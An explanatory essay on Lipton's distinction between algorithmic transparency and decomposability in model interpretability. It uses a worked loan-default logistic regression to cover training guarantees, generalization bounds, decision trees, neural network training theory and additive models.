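# Algorithmic transparency and decomposability: two ways to understand a machine's reasoning

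## Two ways to understand a learned model

Algorithmic transparency and decomposability are two ways to understand a machine-learning model. Algorithmic transparency means understanding the procedure that trained the model well enough to predict what it will do, for example that it will reach a single best solution. Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation in the trained model has a meaning a person can state. Zachary Lipton separated the two under these names in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), while trying to work out what researchers mean when they call a model "interpretable". Later writers have used both terms in other senses.

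### What a supervised model is

Both ideas come from work on supervised learning, in which a program learns to predict an answer from past cases where the answer is known. For example, a lender might have files on several thousand old loans. Each file contains *features*, which are input variables such as the number of late payments, and a *label*, which records whether the borrower defaulted. The lender wants a formula that uses a new applicant's features to make a good guess at their label.

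That formula is the *model*. The lender chooses its general shape beforehand but leaves some of its numbers, called *parameters* or weights, to be set later. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook Lipton co-wrote, compares them to knobs. The formula is useless at random settings, and training searches for settings that make it work.

The search is guided by a *loss*, a number that measures how far the model's predictions fall from the recorded labels. The *training algorithm* searches for parameters that give a low loss, often using some version of gradient descent. It computes how a small change to each parameter would affect the loss, shifts the parameter in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. A low loss on old files does not guarantee good predictions for new applicants, so practitioners usually hold back part of the data and test the finished model on it.

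The textbook describes a supervised learning algorithm as a function that takes a dataset and returns another function, the learned model. The algorithm and the model are therefore two separate things to understand. In lending, for example, the training algorithm runs over thousands of loan files once, or once per retraining, while the model runs over a single file each time somebody applies.

### A model of loan default

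Suppose the lender's model is this:

log-odds of default = −2.0 + 0.8 × late payments + 2.5 × debt ratio − 0.1 × years of credit history

The numbers are invented, but the model has a standard form called *logistic regression*. The odds of default are the probability that the borrower defaults divided by the probability that the borrower repays, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. The debt ratio compares the applicant's debts with their income. The model's four parameters are the starting value of −2.0 and one weight for each of the three features.

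An applicant comes in with 2 late payments, a debt ratio of 0.6 and 5 years of credit history.

| Part of the model | Applicant's value | Weight | Contribution to log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | | −2.0 |
| Late payments | 2 | 0.8 | +1.6 |
| Debt ratio | 0.6 | 2.5 | +1.5 |
| Years of credit history | 5 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| Total | | | 0.6 |

Logistic regression converts log-odds into a probability using an S-shaped curve called the sigmoid. Google's *Logistic regression*, a page from a machine-learning course, gives the formula as 1 / (1 + e^−z), where z is the log-odds. When z is 0.6, the probability of default is about 65%.

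To automate a decision fully, someone must also feed the model's prediction into a decision rule, as Lipton notes in the 2018 journal version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. This lender's rule is to refuse anyone whose predicted probability is above 50%, which is the same as log-odds above zero, so the lender refuses the applicant.

The usual loss for logistic regression is the log-loss, which *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (Schwartz, Wang and Fang, 2025) gives in full. For each past borrower, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what actually happened. The model gave our applicant a 65% probability of default. If the applicant were a past borrower who had defaulted, the loss would be −ln 0.65, or about 0.43. If they had repaid, it would be −ln 0.35, or about 1.05. A model that gave a 99% probability of default to somebody who repaid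 would have a loss of about 4.6, so confident mistakes produce large losses. Training looks for the four parameters that minimize the average loss over all past borrowers.

Lenders use models of this kind. Schwartz and colleagues report that logistic regression and its close relatives still dominate default modelling, mainly because people can interpret them. Lipton cites a technical report from FICO, the American credit-scoring company, which gives the same reason for the same choice; the features in that report include late payments and debt ratio. In practice the lender often converts the weights into a *scorecard*, a table of points. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (Poretschkin and Naeven, 2026) includes a scorecard on which an applicant who has never been 30 to 59 days late with a payment gets 8 points, one who has been late once loses 13, and one who has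 been late twice or more loses 29. Its points are scaled so that 20 more double the odds of repayment. The 37-point difference between a clean record and two late payments therefore cuts the odds to a little over a quarter of what they would be with a clean record.

A logistic regression with four parameters is still an easy case. Schwartz and colleagues concede that logistic regression is often too simple to capture the patterns in the data. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reports on workshops that European supervisors held with 13 banks. The AI models those banks used for credit scoring were mainly built from decision trees, which sort applicants through a series of yes-or-no splits. If either form of understanding is hard to get for a model with four parameters, it will be at least as hard to get for these models.

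### Two questions about one model

How did the lender arrive at this model, and would training arrive there again?

One way to understand a learned model is to study its loss and training algorithm. The log-loss of a logistic regression is *convex*, so any point that is lowest among its neighbors is also the lowest anywhere. Two analysts who start from different random settings and work from the same files should therefore end up with the same four numbers, given some mild conditions on the data. They can know this without looking at the numbers, and the same argument applies to next year's files.

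What does each part mean?

Here a person reads the formula and doesn't need to know about gradient descent. The weight of 0.8 means that, with the other features held fixed, each additional late payment adds 0.8 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by e^0.8, or about 2.2.

A person can have one answer without the other. If the lender's files had no column headings, only A, B and C, training would produce the same four numbers and every proof about it would still hold, but nobody could say what the 0.8 stands for. If a consultant instead gave the lender the formula with its headings, without explaining where it came from, the lender could interpret each weight but could not tell whether it was the best weight or what a new round of training would produce.

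*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) similarly separates the question of whether someone could retrain a model from the analysis of its computations. Whether a model can be retrained is related to Lipton's idea, but I think any such test is weaker, because a team can repeat a well-documented training procedure exactly without being able to predict the result.

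### Lipton's scheme

Lipton divides the ways of making a model interpretable into two categories. *Transparency* concerns how the model works. *Post-hoc explanation* concerns what else one can learn from the model once it exists, and it need not explain how the model works.

Transparency comes at three levels. Lipton calls transparency of the whole model *simulatability*. A model is simulatable if a person can take its inputs and parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the prediction. The loan model qualifies because the table above shows every calculation except one exponential. Lipton admits that "reasonable" is vague, but the 2016 paper gives a rough sense of scale. It suggests that most people could simulate a linear model with 20 parameters and that few would claim to hold a thousand in mind at once. By 2018 Lipton had added that a model can be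 easy to simulate for one case but far too large to take in whole. A decision tree, for example, may have an enormous number of branches, while any one prediction follows a single short path through them.

*Decomposability* is transparency at the level of a model's parts. Each input, parameter and calculation must have an intuitive explanation. In Lipton's example, a branch in a medical decision tree corresponds to a plain description, such as all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. The inputs matter because people can't interpret a weight unless they understand the feature it multiplies. Even a model with a simple formula fails if its features are anonymous or if engineers have processed them beyond recognition.

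*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training algorithm. For linear models, Lipton writes, we understand the shape of the error surface (the loss as a function of the model's parameters) and can prove that training will converge to a unique solution, even on datasets nobody has seen yet. The 2018 version adds that this might give some confidence in a system that retrains itself automatically on new data. According to Lipton, deep learning lacked this form of transparency because its training methods, though powerful in practice, could not be guaranteed in advance to work on a new problem.

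Post-hoc explanations include verbal accounts, pictures of what a network has learned, and comparisons with similar past cases. The refused applicant, for example, might get a letter saying that the application resembled those of several earlier borrowers who defaulted. The letter could be true and useful, but it would leave out the formula. People mostly explain themselves this way too. Lipton points out that humans have none of the three kinds of transparency, and that people may make a decision by one process and explain it by another. Post-hoc methods can explain an opaque model without reducing its accuracy, but Lipton also stresses that the explanations can be plausible and misleading. College officials, for instance, credited admissions decisions to "leadership", an explanation that often disguised racial discrimination.

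### Why divide the word at all

Lipton complained that papers kept declaring models interpretable without saying what this meant. Either everyone agreed on a definition that nobody had written down, or the term was ill-defined and claims about it had, in the words of the 2018 version, "a quasi-scientific character". Lipton's reading of the literature suggested that the term was ill-defined. Researchers wanted interpretability for quite different reasons. Some wanted grounds for trusting a model, and others hoped for clues about causes or for evidence that a model would hold up in changed conditions. A person refused a loan might want it for other reasons, such as to strengthen the next application or to contest a mistaken premise in the last one.

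According to Lipton, these demands all reflect a gap between what training optimises and what people care about. If accuracy on test data captured everything, nobody would ask for an interpretation. The gap varies from case to case, so calling a model "interpretable" does not establish that the model fills it. Lipton therefore recommends that any claim about interpretability start with a specific definition. Researchers can then show directly that a model has a given form of transparency, but for a post-hoc explanation they must state its purpose and give evidence that it serves that purpose.

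With four parameters, the loan model is interpretable in all three senses of transparency, so the choice of definition hardly matters. If it had four thousand features, the proof about training would still hold, but no one could work through a prediction by hand.

The field has largely not followed this advice. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) still names the lack of an agreed definition as one of two reasons why research on interpretability is ill-posed. In interviews with 15 practitioners and academics who work on language processing, *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) found that 7 treated "interpretability" and "explainability" as interchangeable. Ten took interpretability to mean understanding the model itself, including its inner workings, and one interviewee included how the weights are updated, which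 is a fact about training. The sample is small, but that last answer combines the two things Lipton separated.

### From a blog post to a journal

Lipton, then a doctoral student at the University of California, San Diego, drew this distinction before it had its current names, in *The Myth of Model Interpretability*, an April 2015 post on the data-science site KDnuggets. Lipton was challenging the popular belief that logistic regression is interpretable and neural networks are black boxes. Most of the post is about how hard it is to interpret a model's weights when there are a million features or the features are heavily processed. Lipton then describes another sense of interpretability, in which someone might not know how a model works inside and out and yet "understand the learning algorithm that created it" well enough to say whether the model is the best in its class and how it will do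 on unseen examples. Lipton added that end-users more commonly want to understand the model itself.

The names first appeared in the 2016 paper, written for a workshop on human interpretability at the International Conference on Machine Learning in New York. The paper also slightly narrowed the idea of understanding the algorithm. The post had included knowing in advance how well a model generalises, whereas the paper's main example is convergence to a unique solution, which concerns the search and not how good the answer will be for new applicants. The magazine ACM Queue published a revised version in its May–June 2018 issue, and *Communications of the ACM* published it that October.

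Every version of the paper covers only supervised learning. Lipton left out reinforcement learning, where a program learns by acting and collecting rewards. He originally explained that he was interested in the claim about linear models and neural networks. In the 2018 version, he added that most real-world applications used supervised learning. The paper leaves extending the analysis to reinforcement learning to future work.

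## Algorithmic transparency: what can be proved about training

If the lender retrains its loan model every January on the latest files, an analyst who understands the training procedure can know some things about next January's model before those files exist. Lipton raised three possible guarantees, in the paper and in the earlier KDnuggets post: convergence, uniqueness and a limit on error for new cases. Each needs its own proof, and a model can have one without the others.

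*Convergence* means that training settles instead of wandering or diverging. If training converges, a lender can leave the program running overnight and expect it to finish. This guarantee is weak on its own, because training may settle where the loss is still high. Schmidt (2017), in *Gradient Descent, Newton-like Methods*, gives the general result that, with small enough steps and under weak conditions, gradient descent reaches a *stationary point*, where the loss has no slope in any direction. If the loss is also convex, no other point has a lower loss.

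*Uniqueness* means that only one set of parameters has the lowest loss. An auditor who has the lender's files and settings can repeat the training and compare the resulting parameters with the lender's. If the two sets differ by more than rounding error, the lender used different files or settings, or stopped training early.

A *generalization bound* is an upper limit on the gap between a model's error rate on the training files and its error rate on new cases. The lender can add this limit to the error rate on the training files to get an upper limit on the error rate for new cases.

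### Why penalized logistic regression has one solution

Analysts often add an *L2 penalty* to the logistic loss, which is a charge for large weights. Training then minimizes

f(w) = Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ w·xᵢ)) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

Here w is the list of weights, xᵢ is the list of borrower i's features, and yᵢ is +1 if that borrower defaulted and −1 if not. The sum is the log-loss over all past borrowers. The last term is λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights, where λ is a positive number that the analyst chooses.

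To show that f has a single lowest point, we need its curvature. The *Hessian*, a table of second derivatives, contains the curvature in every direction. For this loss it is

X'SX + λI

X is the table of features with one row per borrower, X' is the same table with rows and columns swapped, and I is the identity matrix. S is a diagonal matrix with an entry of p(1 − p) for each borrower, where p is the model's predicted probability that the borrower defaults. A borrower with a predicted probability of 65% has an entry of about 0.23.

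The curvature in a direction v of length one is then

Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)(xᵢ·v)² + λ

Each term in the sum is a positive number times a square, so the sum can't be negative and the curvature is at least λ everywhere. If two different sets of weights tied for the lowest loss, the loss halfway between them would be even lower, because the loss curves upward along the straight line joining them. A tie is therefore impossible. The loss also can't keep falling as the weights grow, because the penalty grows without limit, so exactly one set of weights has the lowest loss.

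The proof holds for any files, including next January's, but it takes λ and the choice of features as given. Two analysts who choose different values of λ will each get a unique solution, but the solutions will differ.

### How quickly training gets there

Curvature also determines the speed of gradient descent. For example, the bowl-shaped loss f(w) = ½(w₁² + 4w₂²) has its lowest point at zero and a curvature of 1 along w₁ and 4 along w₂. With a step size of 0.4, gradient descent subtracts 0.4 times the slope from each weight. The slopes are w₁ and 4w₂, so each step multiplies w₁ by 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 and w₂ by 1 − 1.6 = −0.6.

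Training moves the weights from (10, 10) to (6, −6), then (3.6, 3.6), then (2.16, −2.16). The second weight overshoots every time, but the distance to the solution still shrinks to 0.6 of its previous value with each step. After ten steps, about 0.6% of the original distance remains (0.6¹⁰). An analyst can work this out for every starting point without running anything.

A similar argument works for the penalized logistic loss, although it isn't exactly quadratic. Schmidt shows that its curvature always lies between λ and an upper bound that depends on the features, and these two bounds guarantee a rate of progress.

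The guarantee fails if the steps are too large. In the example, a step size of 0.5 multiplies w₂ by −1, so w₂ alternates between two values forever, and a larger step size makes its magnitude grow. The limit is 2 divided by the largest curvature. For unpenalized logistic regression, *Finite-Sample Performance of Gradient Descent in Logistic Regression with Gaussian Design* (Chen and Mazumdar, 2026) puts the limit at about 8 when the features follow a standard bell curve and examples are plentiful. It also cites a proof that steps outside the safe range can leave gradient descent in a permanent cycle, even when a unique solution exists.

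A proof of convergence also doesn't show that a particular run lasted long enough. The MMiDS Textbook's *Application* section on logistic regression, from an online mathematics course for data science, predicts whether airline passengers were satisfied. The code takes 1,000 steps of size 0.001, although the textbook's formula allows steps of about 0.17. By a rough calculation, the run covers only about a fifth of the distance to the solution in a direction of average curvature. The textbook then interprets the resulting weights.

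For some algorithms, proving that the weights settle is harder than proving that the loss does. Yurii Nesterov published a faster variant of gradient descent in 1983, and mathematicians have long known how quickly it lowers a smooth convex loss. But if many sets of weights tie for the lowest loss, that result doesn't show whether the weights settle on one set or keep drifting among them. *Point Convergence of Nesterov's Accelerated Gradient Method* (2025) gives a proof that they settle, which its authors found with heavy help from ChatGPT.

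### Where linear models lose the guarantee

Without the penalty, the curvature argument can fail even for logistic regression. Suppose the lender's files list late payments twice, in identical columns from two databases. A weight of 0.8 on the first column and 0 on the second gives the same predictions as 0.4 on each, or as 5 and −4.2. Raising one weight while lowering the other by the same amount doesn't change the loss, so the curvature in that direction is zero and infinitely many solutions are equally good.

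Gradient descent still converges here, but the final weights depend on the starting weights. The loss always has the same slope with respect to both columns' weights, so training changes them equally and never alters the difference between them. Two analysts with different random starts would report different weights but make identical predictions. An L2 penalty favors an equal split, because 0.4² + 0.4² is less than 0.8² + 0².

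Some redundancies are harder to spot than exact duplicates. The airline model has separate columns for business, economy and economy-plus class, and a starting value. Every passenger flies in exactly one class, so adding 1 to all three class weights and subtracting 1 from the starting value changes no prediction (the textbook rescales its columns, but the same redundancy remains). The textbook remarks that the economy column seems to have the most negative influence, but that column's weight is one of infinitely many that would fit equally well, which matters when interpreting it.

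The other failure occurs when the data are *perfectly separable*, meaning that some weighted sum of the features sorts every past borrower correctly. This would happen, for example, if everyone with three or more late payments defaulted and nobody else did. Doubling all the weights of a model that sorts the borrowers correctly makes each prediction more confident, which lowers the loss, and doubling them again lowers it further. For one correctly sorted borrower, the loss is 0.31 at log-odds of 1, 0.007 at 5, and 0.00005 at 10. The loss keeps falling but never reaches zero, so no finite set of weights is best.

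*Large Stepsizes Accelerate Gradient Descent for Regularized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Marion and Bartlett, 2025) explains that gradient descent on such data sends the weights to infinity, while their proportions settle at those that leave the widest margin between the two groups. The lender would therefore learn the relative sizes of the weights, but the probabilities would depend on when training stopped. A penalty restores a unique, finite solution.

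Lipton's claim about linear models therefore needs a condition. It is true for every dataset if training includes an L2 penalty on all the weights. Otherwise, whether it is true depends on the data, which someone has to check first.

### Error on new cases

None of these results shows whether the model predicts well on new cases. *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods* (Weissmann, 2026) treats that as a separate question from training. For a model that sorts people into two groups, the training error is the share of past cases it gets wrong, and the true error is the probability that it gets a new case wrong.

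The simplest bound relating the two comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of many independent observations is likely to stray from its expected value. For one model fixed in advance and n past cases, the probability that the two error rates differ by more than ε is at most 2exp(−2nε²). If the lender chooses among M candidate models, the probability that any of them is off by more than ε is at most M times as large. Setting that probability to δ and solving for ε gives

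gap ≤ √( ln(2M/δ) / 2n )

with probability at least 1 − δ, for all M models at once.

Suppose the lender writes 1,000 candidate scoring rules, tests them on 10,000 old loans, and wants 95% confidence. ln(2 × 1,000 / 0.05) is about 10.6. Dividing by 20,000 and taking the square root gives 0.023, or 2.3 percentage points. If the best rule misjudged 12% of the old loans, the lender can be 95% confident that it will misjudge at most 14.3% of new ones. Because the bound covers every candidate, it holds no matter how the lender chose among them.

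| Candidate models | Largest gap with 10,000 cases, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 points |
| 1,000 | 2.3 points |
| 1 million | 3.0 points |
| Every setting of 4 weights stored in 32 bits each | 6.8 points |
| Every setting of 1 million such weights | about 3,330 points |

The gap grows slowly at first, since M appears inside a logarithm. But an error rate can't change by more than 100 points, so the last row gives the lender no information. Sharper bounds exist, but Simon, Kunin and colleagues write in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) that neural networks still generalize better than the classical theory can guarantee or explain.

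The first row applies to a finished model that the lender tests on files held back from training. The calculation is the same for a four-weight formula as for a network nobody understands, which makes a held-out test more useful than most theory for judging a particular model. But the lender can get the result only after training the model, and has to test it again after every retraining.

All these figures require old and new cases to come independently from the same source. If the lender expands into another country, or a recession begins, the 2.3 points no longer apply. The same is true if the old files include only people the lender approved, while the new applicants include everyone.

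With stronger assumptions, theorists can prove more. Chen and Mazumdar assume that the features follow a bell curve and that the outcomes follow a logistic formula with some true weights. They prove that gradient descent gets close to those weights, with an error that shrinks as the square root of the number of examples grows, so four times the data halves it. A lender couldn't rely on this result directly, because counts of late payments don't follow a bell curve and nothing guarantees that defaults follow a logistic formula.

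### Decision trees

A decision tree has no slope for gradient descent to follow. The traditional *greedy* method tries every possible first question, keeps the one that best separates defaulters from repayers, and then does the same within each branch without revisiting earlier choices. The procedure always finishes, and with a fixed rule for ties it produces the same tree from the same files, but that tree may not be a good one.

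For example, suppose a quarter of borrowers have both a mortgage and a car loan, a quarter have neither, a quarter have only a mortgage, and a quarter have only a car loan, and that borrowers default exactly when they have one loan but not both. Splitting on either loan alone leaves half of each group defaulting, so neither split looks useful, although a tree that splits on both would classify everyone correctly. Van der Linden, Vos and colleagues (2024) point out in *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* that, in theory, a greedy tree can be arbitrarily larger than the best one.

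Newer methods can prove that a tree is optimal. *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) describes how the fastest of them work. These methods score each tree by its error rate plus a small penalty for each leaf, and search for the lowest score while keeping upper and lower bounds on the best score each part of the search could achieve. If the program has found a tree that starts with late payments and scores 0.15, and can show that every tree starting with debt ratio scores at least 0.17, it can discard all of those trees without building them. When no remaining tree could score lower than the best one found, the program has proved that tree optimal.

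This certificate differs from the guarantee for logistic regression. It means that no tree within the size limit scores better on these files than the certified tree, but other trees may tie with that tree or come very close. Many programs first turn continuous features into yes-or-no questions, such as whether income exceeds each of a few chosen thresholds. The certificate then covers only trees built from those questions.

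The main obstacle is computing time. Finding the best tree of a limited size is *NP-hard*, which means that no known method does it efficiently in every case. The lender can know in advance that a search will return an optimal tree if it finishes, but not whether it will finish in time. Van der Linden and colleagues could find optimal trees for datasets with up to hundreds of thousands of cases, but according to Babbar and colleagues, such methods still struggle with hundreds of features or with deep trees. *Anytime Optimal Decision Tree Learning with Continuous Features* (2026) still describes NP-hardness as a severe limit.

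Babbar and colleagues cite an average accuracy gap of one to two percentage points between greedy and optimal trees, with gaps of up to ten on some datasets. On numeric data, *Optimal Classification Trees for Continuous Feature Data Using Dynamic Programming with Branch-and-Bound* (2025) found that optimal trees were on average 5% more accurate on test data than trees from CART, a standard greedy method, under the same size limit. However, in a comparison that included 109 real datasets, van der Linden and colleagues found that greedy trees without a depth limit could match or beat the accuracy of optimal ones as the data grew, but stayed larger even with more data.

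Babbar and colleagues propose a compromise that searches thoroughly near the top of the tree and greedily near the bottom. It runs more than 100 times faster than the best exact methods with a negligible loss of performance, but the lender no longer gets a full certificate. Many lenders combine hundreds of greedy trees into one model, and a certificate for a single tree doesn't cover the combination.

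### A neural network with two weights

A very small network shows what goes wrong with the curvature argument. The network f(x) = abx has two layers, with one weight in each (a and then b), and is trained to reproduce y = x. If the inputs have an average square of one, the loss is ½(ab − 1)².

Any pair of weights whose product is 1 fits perfectly, including (1, 1), (2, 0.5), (100, 0.01) and (−1, −1). These pairs all compute the same function and make the same predictions, so an auditor who retrained this network and got different weights could conclude nothing from the difference. In a larger network, however, different solutions can fit the training data equally well and disagree about new cases.

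The loss also has a stationary point that isn't a solution. The slopes of the loss, b(ab − 1) and a(ab − 1), are both zero when a and b are zero. There the network predicts 0 for every input, and a training run that starts there never moves. Moving to (0.1, 0.1) lowers the loss slightly, while moving to (0.1, −0.1) raises it, so the point is a *saddle* rather than a local minimum. Convergence to a stationary point was enough for a convex loss, but here it doesn't guarantee a good fit.

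The solution isn't unique, but when the training steps are very small, anyone who knows the starting point can calculate which one training will reach. Such steps leave a² − b² almost unchanged, an example of what Simon and colleagues call a conservation law. If training starts at a = 2 and b = 0.1, it must therefore end near a = 2.06 and b = 0.49.

The step size also rules out some solutions. At any perfect fit, the largest curvature is a² + b². With a step size of 0.4, gradient descent is stable only where this curvature is below 2/0.4 = 5. It can settle at (2, 0.5), where the curvature is 4.25, but not at (3, 0.33), where the curvature is about 9.1.

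### What theorists can predict about larger networks

In 2016, Lipton argued that deep learning lacked algorithmic transparency, partly because there was no guarantee that training would succeed and partly because nobody understood how the training methods worked. Ten years later, theorists understand those methods rather better.

Simon and colleagues point out that researchers can record every weight, gradient and loss value during training, and that the obstacle to understanding it is complexity. They believe a scientific theory of training, which they call "learning mechanics", is emerging, but concede that engineers still find their training methods largely by trial and error. Learning mechanics mostly aims to predict average behavior accurately, whereas classical theory aimed for guarantees that cover the worst case.

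The clearest proofs concern very wide networks. As the number of units in each layer grows toward infinity, with a common scaling of the initial weights, each weight moves less during training, but the small movements together still change the output substantially. Theorists can then approximate the network with a model that is linear in its weights, which makes training with a squared-error loss a convex problem. They can calculate the predictor that training will reach and estimate its error on new data.

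However, the network's internal representations barely change in this limit. Real networks learn new features of their inputs, so the simplified theory often overestimates how much data they need. Theorists have found another way to take the limit, with smaller initial outputs, that lets networks learn features, but training no longer reduces to a linear problem. The linear approximation may still be useful in some cases. Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that it roughly describes fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained language model.

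Work on the *edge of stability* started from an observation. According to the classical rule, gradient descent with step size η should become unstable where the largest curvature of the loss exceeds 2/η. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues trained three kinds of network on small photographs, using the whole dataset at every step. The largest curvature rose to about 2/η and then stayed there. The loss kept falling over the long run, even though the classical rule no longer guaranteed that it would.

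Theorists can now explain much of this. Once the curvature passes the limit, the weights oscillate along the steepest direction. The oscillations push them toward flatter regions, which lowers the curvature again. In 2025, Cohen and colleagues averaged over the oscillations to derive a smooth path, the *central flow*, that closely matches real training runs. Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, derives the same path for losses shaped like a steep-sided valley with a gently sloping floor. Berthier's results are unproved, and the paper calls them conjectures with strong supporting evidence. The derivation also has to assume that the path stays within the stable region, an assumption that Berthier notes can fail in artificial examples.

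Researchers do have proofs about large steps for logistic regression. Wu and colleagues show that, for separable data with a small L2 penalty, suitably large steps make the loss rise and fall at first but reach the solution in roughly the square root of the number of steps that small ones need. Gong and Li (2026) prove in *Improved Convergence of Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* that, for separable data without a penalty, gradient descent with a large enough step size reaches any target loss ε in a number of steps that grows only as a power of ln(1/ε). Theorists were still improving the results for this simple model in October 2026, which suggests they are far from proofs about large networks.

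*Scaling laws* are the most practically useful form of predictability. Within one family of networks, the loss on test data falls along a power-law curve as developers increase computing power, data or the number of parameters. If the exponent for computing power were 0.05, for example, using ten times as much would multiply the loss by about 0.89. A laboratory can train several small models, fit the curve, and forecast the loss of a model that is too expensive to train more than once.

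Nobody has proved that the curve must continue. Simon and colleagues write that researchers don't yet know why the loss follows a power law or what sets the exponent, and that no theory reliably predicts the exponent from the data and the network's design. Developers have to run new experiments for a new kind of problem before they have a curve to extend. The forecast also covers only the average loss, and two models with the same loss could make different mistakes.

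Lipton's point about guarantees still holds for networks of practical size, because nobody can prove in advance that training will succeed on a new problem. Developers can often forecast how a training run will go, which provides some algorithmic transparency if the term is read broadly.

### What the guarantees leave out

The Hessian in the proof for penalized logistic regression contains the borrowers' features, the predicted probabilities and λ, but not the labels. If someone swapped the labels "defaulted" and "repaid" throughout the files, training would still converge to a unique solution, but that solution would be wrong about nearly everyone. The proof therefore can't show whether the labels are accurate or fair.

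A generalization bound treats the labels as the truth. Lipton gives the example of a model that forecasts crime to help a police force decide where to send officers. If the force has over-policed some neighborhoods, its records will contain more crime there. A model could predict future records of the same kind very accurately and lead the force to send still more officers to those neighborhoods.

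Using a model can also change the process that produces its data. Lipton describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. These patients did die less often in the hospital's records, because doctors had treated them more aggressively. If a hospital used the model to decide who needed urgent care, patients with asthma would get less of the treatment that had kept them alive. This could happen even if training had converged perfectly, and tests on held-out records would not reveal the problem.

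These guarantees also concern the whole set of files or an average over future cases, while a refused applicant wants to know about one case. Even if the lender proved that its four weights are the single best set and that the model misjudges at most 14.3% of applicants, the applicant would not know whether the late payments or the debt ratio had led to the refusal, or whether the decision was a mistake. Explaining the refusal requires looking at the weights and the applicant's file.

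## Decomposability: models whose inputs and parameters can be read

The refused applicant's log-odds of 0.6 are the sum of a starting value of −2.0, +1.6 for late payments, +1.5 for the debt ratio and −0.5 for credit history. Without the late payments, the total would have been −1.0, which is a 27% probability of default, and the lender would have approved the loan. The lender would also have approved it with one fewer late payment, which would have made the total −0.2 and the probability 45%.

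To follow this breakdown, a person has to know how the pieces combine, what the weight of 0.8 means, and what the lender counts as a late payment. These correspond to the calculations, parameters and inputs in Lipton's definition of decomposability.

### Calculations that add up

The loan model's calculation is easy to read because it is a sum. Two late payments add 1.6 whatever the applicant's debts are, so a person can check each contribution separately.

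Even so, the size of a contribution depends on whom the applicant is compared with. The figures above compare the applicant with someone who has no late payments, debts or credit history. Few such people apply for loans, so the lender might prefer to use its average borrower, who has, say, 0.5 late payments, a debt ratio of 0.4 and 10 years of credit history.

| Part of the score | Compared with zero | Compared with the average borrower |
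|---|---|---|
| Starting value | −2.0 | −1.6 |
| Late payments | +1.6 | +1.2 |
| Debt ratio | +1.5 | +0.5 |
| Years of credit history | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Total | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Both columns are correct. Five years of credit history lowers the applicant's risk compared with having none and raises it compared with the average, so a lender could truthfully write in a refusal letter either that it helped the application or that it hurt it.

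The contributions also add up only as log-odds. Removing the late payments would lower the predicted probability of 65% by 38 percentage points, and removing the debts instead would lower it by 36. These two effects sum to 74 points, more than the original 65%. The sigmoid is steep in the middle and flat at the ends, so a contribution's effect on the probability depends on the rest of the applicant's score.

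### Weights as odds ratios

A weight in a logistic regression is easier to read as an *odds ratio*, the factor that multiplies the odds when a feature rises by one unit and the others stay the same. The odds ratio for late payments is about 2.2. A borrower with a 10% probability of default has odds of 1 to 9. With one more late payment, the odds would be about 2.2 to 9, a probability of about 20%.

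The factor is the same for every borrower, but the change in probability depends on the borrower's starting risk. The same late payment would raise one borrower's probability of default from 50% to 69% and another's from 90% to 95%. Multiplying the odds by 2.2 makes default about 2.2 times as likely only when default is rare.

A reader also cannot rank the features by the size of their weights, because each weight depends on the units of its feature. The weight on the debt ratio is 2.5, about three times the weight on late payments, but one unit of debt ratio is the difference between owing nothing and owing as much as one earns. A rise of 0.1 multiplies the odds by e^0.25, or about 1.3. If the lender recorded the ratio as a percentage, training without a penalty would produce a weight of 0.025 and the same predictions.

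### Curves instead of weights

A single weight makes every late payment count the same, and that may be wrong. On the scorecard that Poretschkin and Naeven describe, the first late payment costs an applicant 21 points and the second only 16. A *generalized additive model* allows for this by giving each feature its own curve:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here β₀ is a starting value, each f is a curve for one feature, and g converts the expected outcome to the scale on which the curves add up. For a yes-or-no outcome such as default, that scale is the log-odds. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. To read the model, a person finds the height of each curve at the applicant's value and adds the heights.

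In *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression*, Lou, Caruana and Gehrke (2012) use 1,030 samples of concrete as an example. The concrete's strength rises almost in a straight line with the amount of cement, but its relation to water and to age is curved. A linear model would reduce each curve to a single slope, which they point out would mislead a reader who interpreted it.

Their preferred method fits the curves in stages, each time using the errors that remain. Suppose the model starts by predicting a strength of 36 for every sample, and one sample with plenty of cement has a strength of 50, so the error is 14. The program fits a very small decision tree using only cement, which splits the samples into two groups. Those with more cement are, on average, 7 stronger than predicted, so the program adds a step of that height to the cement curve, which reduces the sample's error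 to 7. The program then fits a small tree for water to the remaining errors, does the same for the other features, and returns to cement. It repeats the cycle until the error on held-out data stops falling. Each curve is the sum of all the small steps for its feature.

An older method builds the curves from *splines*, which are smooth pieces joined end to end, and penalizes wiggliness. Lou and colleagues compared both methods with linear models and with random forests, which combine many full decision trees. With the average error of the spline models set to 1.00, linear and logistic regression had an average error of 1.45, the best models built from small trees 0.95, and random forests 0.84. Curves that a person can look at therefore provided most of the benefit of a complex model.

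But the more accurate curves are less pleasant to look at. Splines gave smooth lines but missed sharp turns, some of which may be real, since lenders and doctors often use fixed thresholds. *BAM* (2026) objects that newer methods, some of which use a small neural network for each feature, allow curves of any shape, which can be hard to interpret. It therefore restricts each curve to a short formula.

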